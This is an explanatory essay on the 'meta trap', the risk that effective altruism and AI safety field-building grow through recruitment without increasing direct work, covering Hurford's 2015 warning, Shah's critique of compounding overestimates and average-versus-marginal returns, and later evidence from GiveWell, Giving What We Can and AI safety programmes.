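# The meta trap in effective altruism and AI safety community building

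## Movement-building and direct work: what the dispute is about

The meta trap is the danger that a movement will get good at growing without getting any better at what it exists to do. Some effective altruists have seen this danger in the success of their own movement at recruiting. Effective altruists try to work out, from evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Peter Hurford, a donor and writer in the movement, named the danger in 2015. Much the same dispute has since arisen in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes.

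The dispute is about a choice that people in the field face. Someone with the right training can spend a year doing safety research or running a course that might bring in several new researchers.

### The multiplier argument

The case for the course is the multiplier argument. If she does research, the field gets one person's work. If the course brings in five people who each do what she would have done, the field gets five times as much and keeps getting it after her year is over. This holds only if the recruits are about as able as she is, would not have come anyway, and do research themselves instead of, say, running more courses.

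An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on these premises. Suppose each of the five recruits is half as productive as the organiser, a third of them would have stayed out of the field without the course, and six in ten end up doing research. The course then adds the equivalent of half a researcher (5 × ½ × ⅓ × 0.6). Over a single year, the organiser would have contributed more by doing research herself. But recruits don't leave after a year, and if these stay for four, the course produces two researcher-years in exchange for one of hers. Career length therefore matters about as much as the premises do, and anyone who expects the decisive period in AI to come soon has to assume shorter careers.

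*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, supports its case with the example of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours argues that if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join, a team of seven would still have added nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, though, and at 1% the gain would be ten careers, not many more than the seven the staff could have supplied themselves. 80,000 Hours grants that the gain from helping people into the field depends on "what they would have done without you". The guide also puts the whole field at "over a thousand" full-time people in 2025, so unless a very large share of them took BlueDot's courses, the two counts probably define the field differently.

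The argument is older than these courses, and it was at first about money. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded both 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, set it out in 2012 in *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*. Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that best fight extreme poverty. By MacAskill's count, volunteers had put in time worth $170,000, the group had moved $1.7 million to recommended charities, and members had pledged a further $68 million. He then adjusted for members who would drop out, gifts people would have made anyway, and money that would go to less effective charities. After these adjustments, he estimated that each dollar's worth of volunteer time had raised $8 in donations and would raise another $130 in the future.

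About 94% of that very large multiplier consisted of promises. MacAskill himself listed several reasons for doubt, including that if meta-charity is such a good idea, there should already have been more of it.

### What counts as meta

Direct work, or object-level work, is work on the problem itself, such as distributing bednets, doing safety research or drafting policy. Meta work aims to cause or improve other people's direct work. Much of it is movement-building, which means recruiting, training, connecting and retaining people. In AI safety this is usually called field-building, or sometimes capacity-building, and includes courses, fellowships, events, student groups, career advice and shared offices.

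Meta work also comes at two levels. First-level meta promotes a specific cause or charity, as when a group raises money for bednets. Second-level meta promotes the movement in general and hopes that direct work will follow. Benjamin Todd, another co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out the difference in his reply to Hurford, after it emerged that Hurford was mainly worried about the second level. A fundraiser for bednets can at least check whether the money arrived, but neither the organiser of a general effective altruism group nor its donors can say beforehand which problem its members will end up working on. A reader of MacAskill's 2012 essay raised the concern that someone who thinks research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or something comparably final) is the most valuable work might fund a meta-charity and then see most of the money it raises go to global poverty.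 In MacAskill's own small sample of 26 members of 80,000 Hours, 34% planned to give to existential risk and 61% to poverty.

So far the definitions are tidy. Real organisations spoil them, and Hurford and Todd sorted the awkward cases differently.

GiveWell is the most important of these. It studies charities and recommends a few to donors, but does not distribute aid such as bednets itself. Jeff Kaufman, who blogs about effective giving, used it in *Metacharities* (2012) as his example of a meta-charity that evaluates, in contrast to those that promote, like Giving What We Can. Todd also counted GiveWell as meta. Hurford acknowledged that people call it meta but set it apart because its staff research which causes and charities are best and had historically put little into marketing. He was willing to treat research into which problems deserve resources first (cause prioritisation) as direct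 work because he thought it less exposed to the trap, whereas Todd classed it as meta.

The definition of meta work affects estimates of how much the movement spends on it. In one tally from the 2015 debate, GiveWell's budget made up $2.1 million of a total of about $4.2 million for all meta organisations, so excluding GiveWell would halve the total.

The Against Malaria Foundation funds bednets, but partner organisations do the work on the ground, so on a strict reading of "direct" the foundation is one step removed from the people it helps. Hurford noticed this and counted it as direct anyway, which seems right but shows that he wasn't reading the word literally.

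Nobody doubts that 80,000 Hours does meta work, but it is less clear which kind. Todd held that Effective Altruism Outreach was the only full-time organisation promoting effective altruism directly, alongside some volunteers and a few projects. By that count, career advice falls outside the second level. Hurford was more concerned with the number of steps between an activity and its result, since a plan can fail at each one. His worry clearly applies to 80,000 Hours, because career advice depends on many steps: the person must take the advice, get the job, stay in it and do it well, and the job must have been worth recommending.

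Because Todd and Hurford used the term differently, Todd could accept most of Hurford's argument and still conclude that the movement needed more meta work. They disagreed partly about the facts and partly about how to use the term, and both disagreements continue in the later debate. Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors that held its first grant round in 2023, defines its remit as projects "one level removed from direct impact", which doesn't help much in classifying an organisation that works at several levels at once. The distinction is even less clear in AI safety. 80,000 Hours counts grantmaking and podcasts as field-building, but notes that direct work can also build the field: an academic who mostly does research may train dozens of students, and SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, was probably many policymakers' first encounter with the subject.

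### From effective altruism to AI safety

By 2015 meta work had become one of the movement's causes, alongside the problems it was meant to help solve. *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), by MIRI, a nonprofit doing theoretical research on AI safety, gives the customary division of causes as the far future, animal welfare, global poverty and "meta", though MIRI thought this division somewhat artificial.

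That summer the movement held its Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's offices in Mountain View, California. The journalist Dylan Matthews described it in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He credited effective altruism with saving lives and taking the suffering of farmed animals seriously. But several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" next to the risk from AI, and it looked to him as if computer science majors had persuaded one another that the best way to save the world was computer science research. He also warned that meta-charity, carried too far, produces a movement that is very good at expanding but not necessarily good at helping people. In both complaints, a group has begun to mistake what interests its members for what the world needs.

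Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They wrote that members focused on AI were a minority and that nobody could defend dismissing the suffering of the poor. They admitted some truth in the charge that the movement was self-congratulatory. But most of their reply concerned the choice of causes, and Hurford was the one who developed the remark about meta-charity into an argument, listing the ways the meta trap can arise.

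Kaufman, who had spoken at the same conference, sided with him. In *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), the text of that talk, Kaufman treated movement growth as a serious rival to global poverty as a cause and wanted the movement to put substantial effort into it. But he did not believe that a movement could "grow, grow, grow" first and turn to helping people later, because he thought an organisation built for growth would not convert into one built for helping. This is a stronger claim than that growth has diminishing returns, which everyone in the dispute accepts. If Kaufman is right, a movement that spent its early years only on recruiting would fail to make the switch even if it recognised the right time to do so.

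In the decade since, AI safety has largely grown into a field of its own. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on it full-time in 2017 at a few dozen. MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), observes that it now has its own momentum and institutions, and that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. Many people now come to the subject without first being involved in effective altruism. *AI safety university groups*, a piece written to encourage students to start such groups, reports that reading groups on AI safety could draw dozens of participants, many of whom general effective altruism outreach would have missed. But the separation is far from complete, and MacAskill also passes on a long list of leading safety researchers who have written or commented on the effective altruism movement's forum.

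The shift has changed what the dispute is about. A course on AI safety promotes a single cause, so it is first-level meta by the definitions above, and Hurford's worry about promoting a movement in the abstract applies only in part. It still applies to some extent because "AI safety" covers many kinds of technical research, as well as policy and public communication, and people inside the field disagree sharply about which of these help. 80,000 Hours reports that some people think the field has done more harm than good so far, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. Someone who recruits for the field as a whole leaves the recruit to settle these questions, much as the organiser of an effective altruism group left the choice of cause open.

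The tension between the two kinds of work has not become easier to resolve. Issawiki's *How meta should AI safety be?* goes back and forth between two views. One is that the way into safety research should be made as pleasant and clear as possible, trusting that a better community will produce better work. The other is that time is so short and capable people so few that nearly all of them should work on the problem directly.

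### The organisations

A student entering AI safety might pass through several organisations. At Harvard, she joins the AI Safety Student Team, a student group, and then takes a course with BlueDot Impact. Next she applies to MATS, a research fellowship in which she works on a project under a mentor for some weeks or months. MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. She meets people from other parts of the field at The Curve, a conference. If she stays in the field, she may work from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that hosts a number of safety organisations and runs its own programmes. She has probably also talked to an adviser at 80,000 Hours by then.

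Few people take all of these steps. The field calls the sequence a chain of impact. It is how a meta organisation's activity is supposed to lead to direct results, and it can fail at any step.

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), pays for a good deal of the chain. It says it has supported AI safety since 2015 and "jumpstarted" the field. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). The largest funder of AI safety work thus grew out of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Hurford and Todd classified differently.

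Coefficient Giving's grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation, The Curve, a number of university groups and 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours recommends field-building as a career, but it is itself a field-builder and receives money from the field's main backer. That is no reason to disbelieve the recommendation, and field-builders are also the people who know the programmes best. Coefficient Giving has surveyed several hundred people in and around the field about what brought them there, but it had also funded many of the programmes that respondents could name.

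## The 2015 warning and its five failure modes

Hurford, who now writes as Peter Wildeford, published his warning on the movement's online forum within two months of the conference at Google. He began by accepting the multiplier argument. He funded meta-charities himself and thought some of them might have the highest expected impact of anything a donor could support. But he worried about a movement that put everything into them, and he described five ways this could go wrong.

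### A broken link

Hurford's main example is a plan to hire someone full-time to find volunteer mentors. The mentors advise new effective altruism chapters at universities, the chapters bring in students, and the students graduate, find jobs and give part of their pay to the charities GiveWell recommends. Hurford admitted this sounds a bit silly, but he had funded a version of it.

He counted five steps between the donor's money and the result, and any of them can go wrong. The organiser may be bad at finding mentors. A chapter may never start, for reasons unrelated to mentoring, or it may start but persuade too few people to donate. If each step has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole plan has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of working. That figure rises to 59% if each step has a 90% chance, and falls to 17% if each has a 70% chance.

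Hurford introduced the point with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Extra detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true, and this applies to movement-building plans, which contain a lot of detail.

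As Hurford said, a plan that will probably fail can still have a high expected value. Suppose each link that holds doubles the good a donation does, and any broken link reduces it to nothing. A donation that would do one unit of good if given directly then has a 33% chance of doing 32 units, for an expected value of about 10.5. Adding a link with probability *p* of holding and multiplier *m* multiplies the expected value by *p* × *m*, so the link is worth adding whenever that product is above 1. If the link has an 80% chance of holding, any multiplier above 1.25 is enough. A donor who made the Linda mistake and put the chance of the whole chain holding at 80% would overestimate the plan's value, but she would still be right to prefer it to a direct gift.

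So the chain argument needs a further premise. That premise could be risk aversion, since some donors would rather have one unit for certain than a one-in-three chance of 32. This is a reasonable way to treat one's own savings, but it is harder to defend when the money is for other people, because the thirty-second child protected from malaria matters as much as the first. The risk also shrinks when a movement backs many plans. If ten such plans succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 2%. Independence is a generous assumption, because ten chapter-building plans could all fail for the same reason, for example if students who promise money at twenty don't give it at thirty. Most links in the chain can also succeed partially. An organiser who finds fifty mentors will probably end up with some good ones and some useless ones, which still produces some benefit. Shah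 (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, noted that a meta organisation which helps many others is very unlikely to find that none of them had any impact. The remaining risk is mostly about whether the organiser succeeds.

The other possible premise, that people overestimate the links, does more damage. Suppose the donor believes that each link has an 80% chance of holding and doubles the value, when the true figures are 60% and 1.5. Each link then multiplies the expected value by 0.9 instead of 1.6. Over five links, she expects about ten times the good of a direct gift, but the true expected value is only 0.59 times that of a direct gift. Neither error looks outrageous at a single link, but the errors compound, as Shah also pointed out about organisations that each overestimate their own impact.

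Hurford's argument depends on estimates being systematically too optimistic, because errors that were too low as often as too high would do much less harm to the case for long chains. The Linda experiment gives some reason to expect systematic optimism, but it is not evidence about how movement-builders make their estimates. One link in Hurford's example could also hold without adding anything, since the mentors might do no better than the organiser would have done by advising the chapters himself. That outcome would still be counted as a success in an estimate based on the number of mentored chapters.

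A donor need not be risk-averse to act on this worry. GiveWell argues that when information is poor, donors get the most from a donation by looking for reasonably high estimated cost-effectiveness combined with the most robust evidence available. The chapter plan does less well by that standard because its high estimate rests on a series of guesses, whereas people can check whether bednets were delivered.

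### Club Club

As a student, Hurford joked about a society called Club Club, which would exist only to perpetuate itself. Its meetings would cover how to advertise the club, recruit members and keep them. He wrote that on his grumpier days he worried effective altruism might turn into this.

This failure requires only a small change to the chapter plan. The chapters tell students that building chapters is the most valuable thing they can do, instead of asking them to give to GiveWell's charities. The students have good reason to believe this, since the same argument persuaded the people who recruited them. If each cohort recruits five times its own number, one organiser leads to a fourth cohort of 625, but nobody has bought a bednet. No link has broken in the sense of the previous argument, because recruitment has gone exactly to plan, and anyone tracking the number of chapters would think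 the plan was succeeding.

Defenders of the multiplier argument can reply that each new organiser adds less as the number of organisers grows, so at some point the argument supports direct work instead. This reply holds if people notice when they have reached that point.

Shah was not worried about Club Club. He argued that every meta organisation helps some other organisation, and that this chain eventually reaches one that does direct work. For the chain to become circular, an organisation in it would have to change direction drastically. This is a good reply when the beneficiary is fixed, as with a group that raises money for bednets. It is less reassuring about a student chapter, whose members decide what to work on after they join, partly on the chapter's advice.

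### Giving to meta to avoid choosing a cause

Hurford thought the movement was wrong to list meta work as a separate cause. Meta work is supposed to help the other causes, so nobody can judge how much good it does without a view about those causes. He suspected that many donors, himself included, gave to meta-charities because it felt like supporting the whole movement and spared them the hard work of choosing the best cause. The donor then learns less, and the movement misses debates it ought to have. He made an exception for cause prioritisation and for recruiting people who might help with it.

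Wildeford (2013) had earlier dealt with the same uncertainty differently. In *Where I'm giving and why*, he wrote that he did not know which causes were best, and that he would give very little and save the rest until he had learned more, which at least makes it clear that the question is still open.

A reader of the 2015 post objected that meta work can be a wise choice for someone who is unsure about causes. Another participant agreed, but only for people who had thought for a long time and were still unsure. The worry was about people who took up meta work instead of thinking because it was easier, which this participant admitted to having partly done. The reply was that people tend to be overconfident, so choosing a cause too firmly is probably a more common error than staying undecided for too long. Nobody in the exchange had data on which error was more common.

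Another comment suggested that donors who give to meta still have to choose between projects. The Centre for Effective Altruism housed both the Global Priorities Project, which worked on policy and priorities, and Effective Altruism Outreach, which promoted the movement. A donor who estimated the expected value of each might find one worth far more than the other, and should then earmark her gift for the better one.

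### The axe

Abraham Lincoln supposedly said that if he had six hours to chop down a tree, he would spend the first four sharpening the axe. Hurford liked the advice but observed that someone who sharpens for all six hours never cuts down the tree. A movement is worse off than the woodcutter because it doesn't know how much time it has.

A woodcutter with a known deadline can work backwards from it to decide when to stop sharpening the axe. Without a deadline, sharpening can look like the better use of every hour. Similarly, if another year of recruiting would make the movement a fifth more capable, and the problem will still be there next year, it seems better to keep recruiting. The same comparison will lead to the same conclusion next year. When to stop growing is a question for a formal model, since comparing one year with the next won't settle it.

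Shah set this trap aside, reasoning that people who fall into the others will overestimate meta work and so do too much of it. That probably explains most cases, but a movement could also do too much meta work because it misjudged how much time is left, even if all its other estimates were correct.

The axe image also makes the switch from preparation to work look easy, because the same person uses the same tool for both. Hurford closed his post by quoting Kaufman's objection to growing first and helping later. Kaufman asserted that the switch would fail without explaining why, but another part of *Why Global Poverty?* suggests a reason. He said that people succeed when they have good feedback loops and otherwise tend to go off in random directions. He thought movement-building provided enough feedback to make progress, but that this feedback was somewhat limited because it is hard to tell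 what made someone join. If so, a movement that recruits for ten years will be large and better at recruiting when it switches, but will have learned next to nothing about helping.

Recruits may also resist the switch. In a separate discussion, one effective altruist said that members complained when the movement's leaders shifted their message towards what the leaders had come to see as higher priorities. The members felt the message no longer represented their views, although recruiters had told them from the start that their role was to help answer a question, not to adopt a fixed ideology. This is one person's account, and a change between causes is a smaller step than the one Kaufman had in mind.

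### Direct work as the best recruiter

Hurford ended on a more hopeful point, that doing direct work very well might be one of the best ways to grow a movement, because good work attracts people and marketing helps only by drawing attention to it. His example was GiveWell, which had focused on research and attracted many donors, including a large foundation. By Todd's definition, though, GiveWell's work would count as meta work done well.

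The evidence comes from GiveWell's *Our work on outreach*, published in April 2014. Staff had given between 50 and 100 talks, held hundreds of meetings with prospective donors and approached journalists, with little result. GiveWell knew how 84 of its 95 largest individual donors had found it. Twenty-two had already been looking for something like GiveWell, and together they had given $4.9 million over three years. Another 21 had come through the philosopher Peter Singer, two through talks and two through networking. Publicity alone had not done much either. A *New York Times* story in December 2007 helped bring about 50,000 visitors to the website, but GiveWell moved only about $30,000 to charities that month. In December 2013, with less than three times as many visitors, it moved more than $4.3 million.

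Hurford himself had questioned these conclusions in a comment under the post. GiveWell estimated that the talks had taken 250 to 500 hours and brought in $200,000 to $400,000 a year. He found the resulting $400 to $1,600 a year per hour very impressive. A GiveWell employee replied that a couple of talks accounted for most of the money, that those donors might have found GiveWell anyway, and above all that the hours came from the founders, who could do more good by spending them on research. The figures therefore show only that research was a better use of the founders' time in 2014, not that outreach fails.

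Three years later GiveWell changed its mind and made outreach a major organisational priority. GiveWell's *Update on our work on outreach* (2017) says money had become a tighter constraint than the quality of its research, because its top charities could use over $200 million more than it expected to send them. Arjmand and Hassenfeld (2022), in *Outreach Update for Board*, give another reason: good research alone had stopped bringing in more money. The money GiveWell moved, excluding its largest funder's, had not grown from 2015 to 2016 and was on course to stay flat in 2017.

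Advertising, which had looked marginal in 2014, now seemed to pay. A first experiment with podcast advertisements cost about $20,000 and brought in $8,000 that GiveWell could trace within the year. A second, at the end of 2017, cost about $100,000 and brought in nearly $90,000 within weeks. GiveWell expected the donors it attracted to be worth $250,000 to $410,000 over five years. GiveWell's staff had said in 2014 that outreach was raising more than it used to because its research had become more credible, and this may partly explain the later results too. That fits Hurford's view that marketing depends on having good work to point to, but it also means that an organisation with good work should at some stage start marketing.

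Later evidence gives his argument more support. GiveWell's funding grew by $104 million from 2020 to 2021, excluding its largest funder and gifts made directly to charities, but Arjmand and Hassenfeld could trace only about $10 million of this to particular outreach efforts. They attributed most of the growth to GiveWell's reputation and to a growing number of people interested in effective giving. Meanwhile, podcast advertising was becoming less efficient. GiveWell spent $1.2 million on it to raise $1.8 million in the last quarter of 2021, up from $450,000 to raise the same amount a year earlier. GiveWell raised $616 million in its 2025 metrics year, up 49%, and its *Metrics Report 2025* attributes the increase largely to returning donors, who gave 77% more than the year before.

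But growth that did not come from GiveWell's own outreach may still come from other people's. The donors it classes as organic often say that they found it through Singer's *The Life You Can Save* or MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, both of which promote effective altruism more broadly. GiveWell was able to neglect recruitment for ten years partly because other people were recruiting for it. If everyone in the movement relied on good work to attract attention, nobody would be doing that recruiting.

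### The two remedies

Hurford did not think that effective altruism was in the trap. He believed it was doing good work and making progress on important problems. As Todd (2015) pointed out in *Why we need more meta*, Hurford had never argued for less meta work. He wanted the movement to adopt two habits that would help it avoid the trap.

One was to scrutinize a plan more closely the more steps it is from impact, asking whether each step adds impact or only another way to fail. Someone proposing the five-link plan above, for example, should be able to defend a probability and a multiplier for every link. This is the right test if the real problem is overestimation, and it still allows long chains when there is good evidence for each link.

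The other was that more effective altruists should have a substantial stake in direct work. Hurford aimed to give half his donations to the best meta projects he knew and half to GiveWell's top charities. He wasn't sure 50% was right but hoped to set an example, and Kaufman split his efforts the same way. Someone who gives half her money directly has to pick a cause, and a movement of such people never faces Kaufman's switch because it has been funding direct work all along. The rule does little about broken links, since the half that goes to meta projects is as exposed to them as before.

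### Schubert's reply

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argued in the comments that people are instead biased towards direct work, because its effects are easy to see, and that they neglect slower ways of becoming more productive. He blamed this bias for much of the time humanity took to make substantial progress. Before the Scientific Revolution, most people produced food or did something similarly direct, whereas most now work on improving production or the skills of those who do. Schubert thought the real trap was the attitude of populists, who have always mocked such jobs as not being real work. He agreed that growth has to stop eventually, but in deciding what to do now he gave great weight to the haste consideration, the argument that recruiting early is worth more because the recruits have longer to contribute and to bring in others.

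The historical argument was new and interesting to Hurford, but it supports some kinds of indirect work better than others. A better plough or better training raises the output of people who already farm, and they can soon tell from the harvest whether it worked. Recruiting for a movement has slower and vaguer results. The causation could also run partly in reverse, since a society can spare people for research only once it has enough food. Still, Hurford couldn't dismiss the argument as irrelevant, because he was suspicious of more than recruitment. He also thought the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, was at risk of falling into the trap.

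He agreed with Schubert that people in general have this bias, but denied that effective altruists do. In his experience, they were far more excited about meta work than about GiveWell's top charities. The haste consideration did not persuade him. Schubert still thought that effective altruists shared the bias, though to a lesser degree, and suggested collecting data.

A reader of Todd's reply checked the movement's 2014 survey and found that about 20% of reported donations, by number rather than amount, had gone to organisations the reader counted as meta. This suggests less enthusiasm for meta work than Hurford described, but he was thinking of the people he met, and those who talk most about effective altruism are likely to be those who enjoy building it. When Todd pressed him, Hurford said his advice was for the forum's readers, who he thought were much keener on meta organisations than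 other people, and not for the world as a whole.

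## Why estimates of movement-building come out too high

Rohin Shah took up Hurford's argument in December 2016. He ran the effective altruism group at Berkeley and helped coordinate groups elsewhere, which was the kind of work Hurford had warned about. Shah thought most meta-charities did great work and deserved more money than they had, but he feared that donors would one day give them too much because of their leverage ratios. A leverage ratio is the value an organisation indirectly produces for each dollar it spends, and some published ratios were very high.

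Shah's version of the worry is about measurement. He dismissed Club Club, one of the five traps in Hurford's *EA risks falling into a meta trap*, by arguing that every chain of impact ends in direct work. Even if that is true, a chain can deliver far less direct work than anyone supposed, and honest organisations can publish figures that make meta work look highly cost-effective when it isn't.

### Errors along the chain

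Suppose five organisations form a chain and each overestimates its effect on the next by 50%. If the organisation at the top multiplies these estimates together, the result will be about 7.6 times too high (1.5⁵). It could report that each dollar does five dollars' worth of good when the true value is 66 cents. Even overestimates of 20% at each link would make the result 2.5 times too high.

The errors multiply only if organisations build on one another's figures. Giving What We Can estimated that an average pledge was worth $73,000, and local groups could use this figure to value the pledges they brought in. Shah suspected that these pledges were worth less than average, since students might be less committed or lose touch. He had also met at least one student who claimed to have signed but whose name was not on the website. Suppose the $73,000 is 50% too high, the group's pledgers give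 two-thirds of the true average, and the group counts three pledges for every two that exist. Its estimate is then 3.4 times too high. Giving What We Can's own figure is less prone to this compounding, because it measures the money that reaches charities and doesn't rely on the charities' estimates of what they do with it.

Shah gave two reasons to expect these estimates to be too high: people are often overconfident, and those who start meta organisations are more likely than others to think such organisations worthwhile. He counted helping many groups at once as a defence against total failure, but it doesn't remove this bias. It limits the damage from bad luck with any one group, but the organisation may still have overvalued all of them in the same way.

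Metrics can also go wrong at every step between supporting a group and helping people. Shah's example was the chapters team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supported local groups that recruited students, who pledged money to charities. Each organisation in such a chain tends to track a proxy metric, something it can count in place of the result that matters. If the team counts large groups, the groups may hold big speaker events and list vaguely interested students as members. If the groups count pledges, they may attract students with free food and press them to sign, and many of those students will soon drop out. Giving What We Can may build its community around people who already earn a salary, because they donate sooner, and the neglected students will forget their pledges, which will still count towards its total. Even the Against Malaria Foundation might focus on a low cost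 per net and avoid places where malaria is worse but nets cost more to deliver. If all of this happened, the foundation would still save lives, but the chapters team might have achieved very little.

Shah didn't believe that it had all happened, though he found weaker versions plausible. Todd asked for a detailed case that these were real problems. Shah reported that local groups sometimes sacrificed the quality of pledges for their number, and that the Berkeley students who pledged had almost no contact with Giving What We Can's community. He couldn't support the case further, because outsiders can see an organisation's metrics but not whether it is chasing them.

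Giving What We Can later supplied some of the missing evidence. Most of the multiplier MacAskill calculated in 2012 came from promised money, so it depended heavily on how many pledgers would keep giving. Shah guessed that the organisation's assumption of a constant dropout rate was too optimistic. Its evaluation for 2020–2022 was more optimistic still, finding that the average pledger's giving held steady or rose slightly over the years because those who stayed gave more. In a discussion of *GWWC's giving multiplier*, an outside evaluator saw no such rise in the data. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) used more data and found that average giving falls. Only about 30% of pledgers still record donations five years after signing. Some of the others may give without recording it, but surveys found no meaningful sign that most of them do. Accounting for the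 decline in giving was enough on its own to lower the estimated value of a pledge by about 35%.

The same evaluation shows how small errors multiply. Whitfield calculated the value of a pledge twice, once with best guesses and once with conservative assumptions. The best guess is about $15,000, the product of four numbers: a new pledger's recorded lifetime donations, discounted for time ($53,445); a correction for unrecorded gifts (114%); the share going to highly effective charities (77%); and the share that Giving What We Can caused (33%). The conservative version uses $44,672, 100%, 50% and 26%. No number falls by much more than a third, but the result falls to less than $6,000. Whitfield considers it very unlikely that every conservative assumption is right at once. If the errors were independent, it would be just as unlikely that every assumption is too optimistic, but overconfidence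 and selection would push them all the same way.

AI safety has longer chains of this kind. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, models several programmes. Its unit is roughly one year of work, done now, by an average research scientist on a relevant topic. For stipends that let undergraduates do safety research, a simple first estimate was 560 such years per $1 million. Including the students' chances of becoming researchers raised this to 2,600, and including their ability and the relevance of their topics raised it to 18,000. Adjusting for productivity, people leaving the field, and a 20% yearly discount on later research then lowered it to 340.

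In the model, paying a talented scientist for a year is worth 170 per $1 million, half as much as the stipends. Four overestimates of about a fifth each, multiplied together, would be enough to produce the stipends' advantage. The scientist's figure is also a guess, since it assumes someone ten times as able as the average researcher, working on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one. The Center calls its assumptions first-pass guesses and intends the models only to support decisions. Comparisons between student programmes are somewhat more reliable, because an error common to all of them largely cancels out. That error doesn't cancel out when the programmes are compared with direct work, which is the comparison that matters for the meta trap.

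Holton made a quicker estimate for AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. If the camp produces a researcher for $30,000 and that person does ten good years of work, $1 million buys 333 years of work. The Center's 20% discount reduces each ten years to about four and a half, and if only half the researchers become scientists, the total falls to about 75. Together, these two reasonable assumptions cut the estimate by more than three-quarters.

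### Average and marginal returns

Shah worried most that donors would mistake an average return for a marginal one. The average return is everything an organisation achieved divided by everything it spent, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will achieve. For a charity that only distributes bednets, the two returns are close, because the next dollar buys more nets, perhaps for places with slightly less malaria. Meta organisations usually run several activities that vary widely in value, and they fund the best ones first.

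Suppose an organisation spends $100,000 on each of three activities, which raise $2 million, $400,000 and $60,000 for charity. It can truthfully report that it raises about $8 for every dollar it spends. But a donor whose money keeps the third activity going raises only 60 cents for every dollar given. This assumes that the organisation could drop the third activity without harming the other two, which Shah acknowledged won't always be true.

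At the time, Giving What We Can reported raising an average of $104 for each dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. Shah had no idea how much the next dollar would raise. He wouldn't have been surprised if it raised less than a dollar on the pessimistic assumptions, which he called very pessimistic. A reader of *Please support Giving What We Can this Spring* had already asked the organisation whether its recent expansion was doing less good per dollar than its earlier work, and it had answered that the marginal return seemed higher than the average.

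80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming 'declining returns' in small charities* argued in 2015 that small organisations often become more efficient as they grow. A bigger team can hire specialists and spread fixed costs, such as legal registration or an annual evaluation, over more work. An idea also sounds less strange once a thousand people have endorsed it. These gains eventually run out, so returns rise at first and fall later, but 80,000 Hours thought Giving What We Can was nowhere near the turning point. Its number of pledgers had roughly doubled in 2014, with a staff of five, and its 1,000 pledges were about 0.01% of the number it might reach if pledging became as common as vegetarianism.

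Shah had cited an average cost to 80,000 Hours of £1,667 for each significant change in someone's career plans. A member of its staff replied that by 2016 the cost was about £300, and that extra workshops produced further changes at about the same cost. The staff member attributed the fall to better materials, better promotion and fixed costs spread over about a million readers a year. Shah was impressed and agreed that economies of scale would probably dominate for some time, although his post had guessed that sharing fixed costs mattered much less than the uneven value of activities. The figures are for recorded plan changes, so they can't show whether a £300 change was worth as much as a £1,667 one.

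Giving What We Can's later results look more like the falling part of the curve. Whitfield's best guess for 2023–2024 is $6 for each dollar spent, down from $30 in 2020–2022, and the conservative figure is 90 cents. Annual costs had risen about two and a half times, while yearly pledges had fallen by about 40%. If costs had stayed at their earlier level, the best guess would have been about $17. Whitfield attributes the extra spending partly to the one-off cost of becoming an independent organisation and partly to deliberate investment in growth, which brought diminishing returns. The effective altruism movement was also growing more slowly, and changes in method lowered the figure further. The return fell even though the organisation was far from saturation, with about 8,000 pledgers in 2023, less than 0.1% of the market that 80,000 Hours had imagined. Giving What We Can expects a marginal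 return of at least 5:1 in the coming years, and pledges recovered from about 600 in 2023 to about 900 in 2024.

### Counting one result several times

Shah invented a donor called Alice to show how several organisations can together claim credit for more good than was done. Alice hears about effective altruism from a local group, attends a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality and starts a company because of 80,000 Hours. She then signs the Founders Pledge, which is for entrepreneurs, and the Giving What We Can pledge. As a result, she does an extra $2,000 of good. Each of the five organisations has spent $1,000 on her, and each may correctly conclude that she would have done nothing extra without its help. All five report a 2:1 ratio of good done to money spent, but together they have spent $5,000 to gain $2,000.

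In *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018), Joey Savoie compared this overcounting to a mistake at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when separate groups each estimated the deaths from a different disease. A staff member added up the estimates for the four biggest killers in one country and found that the sum exceeded the country's total deaths. Savoie, who worked at the meta-charity Charity Science, wanted organisations to share their methods and agree on common ones, but thought the real solution was independent evaluation.

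A commenter objected that deaths have to add up to a total but counterfactual impacts don't. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or programme. Suppose Giving What We Can has one member, Darren, who gives $1 million and would have given nothing without it. Removing either Darren or Giving What We Can would eliminate the donation, so each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million, and so do the two together. These figures are consistent because each compares the real world with a different alternative.

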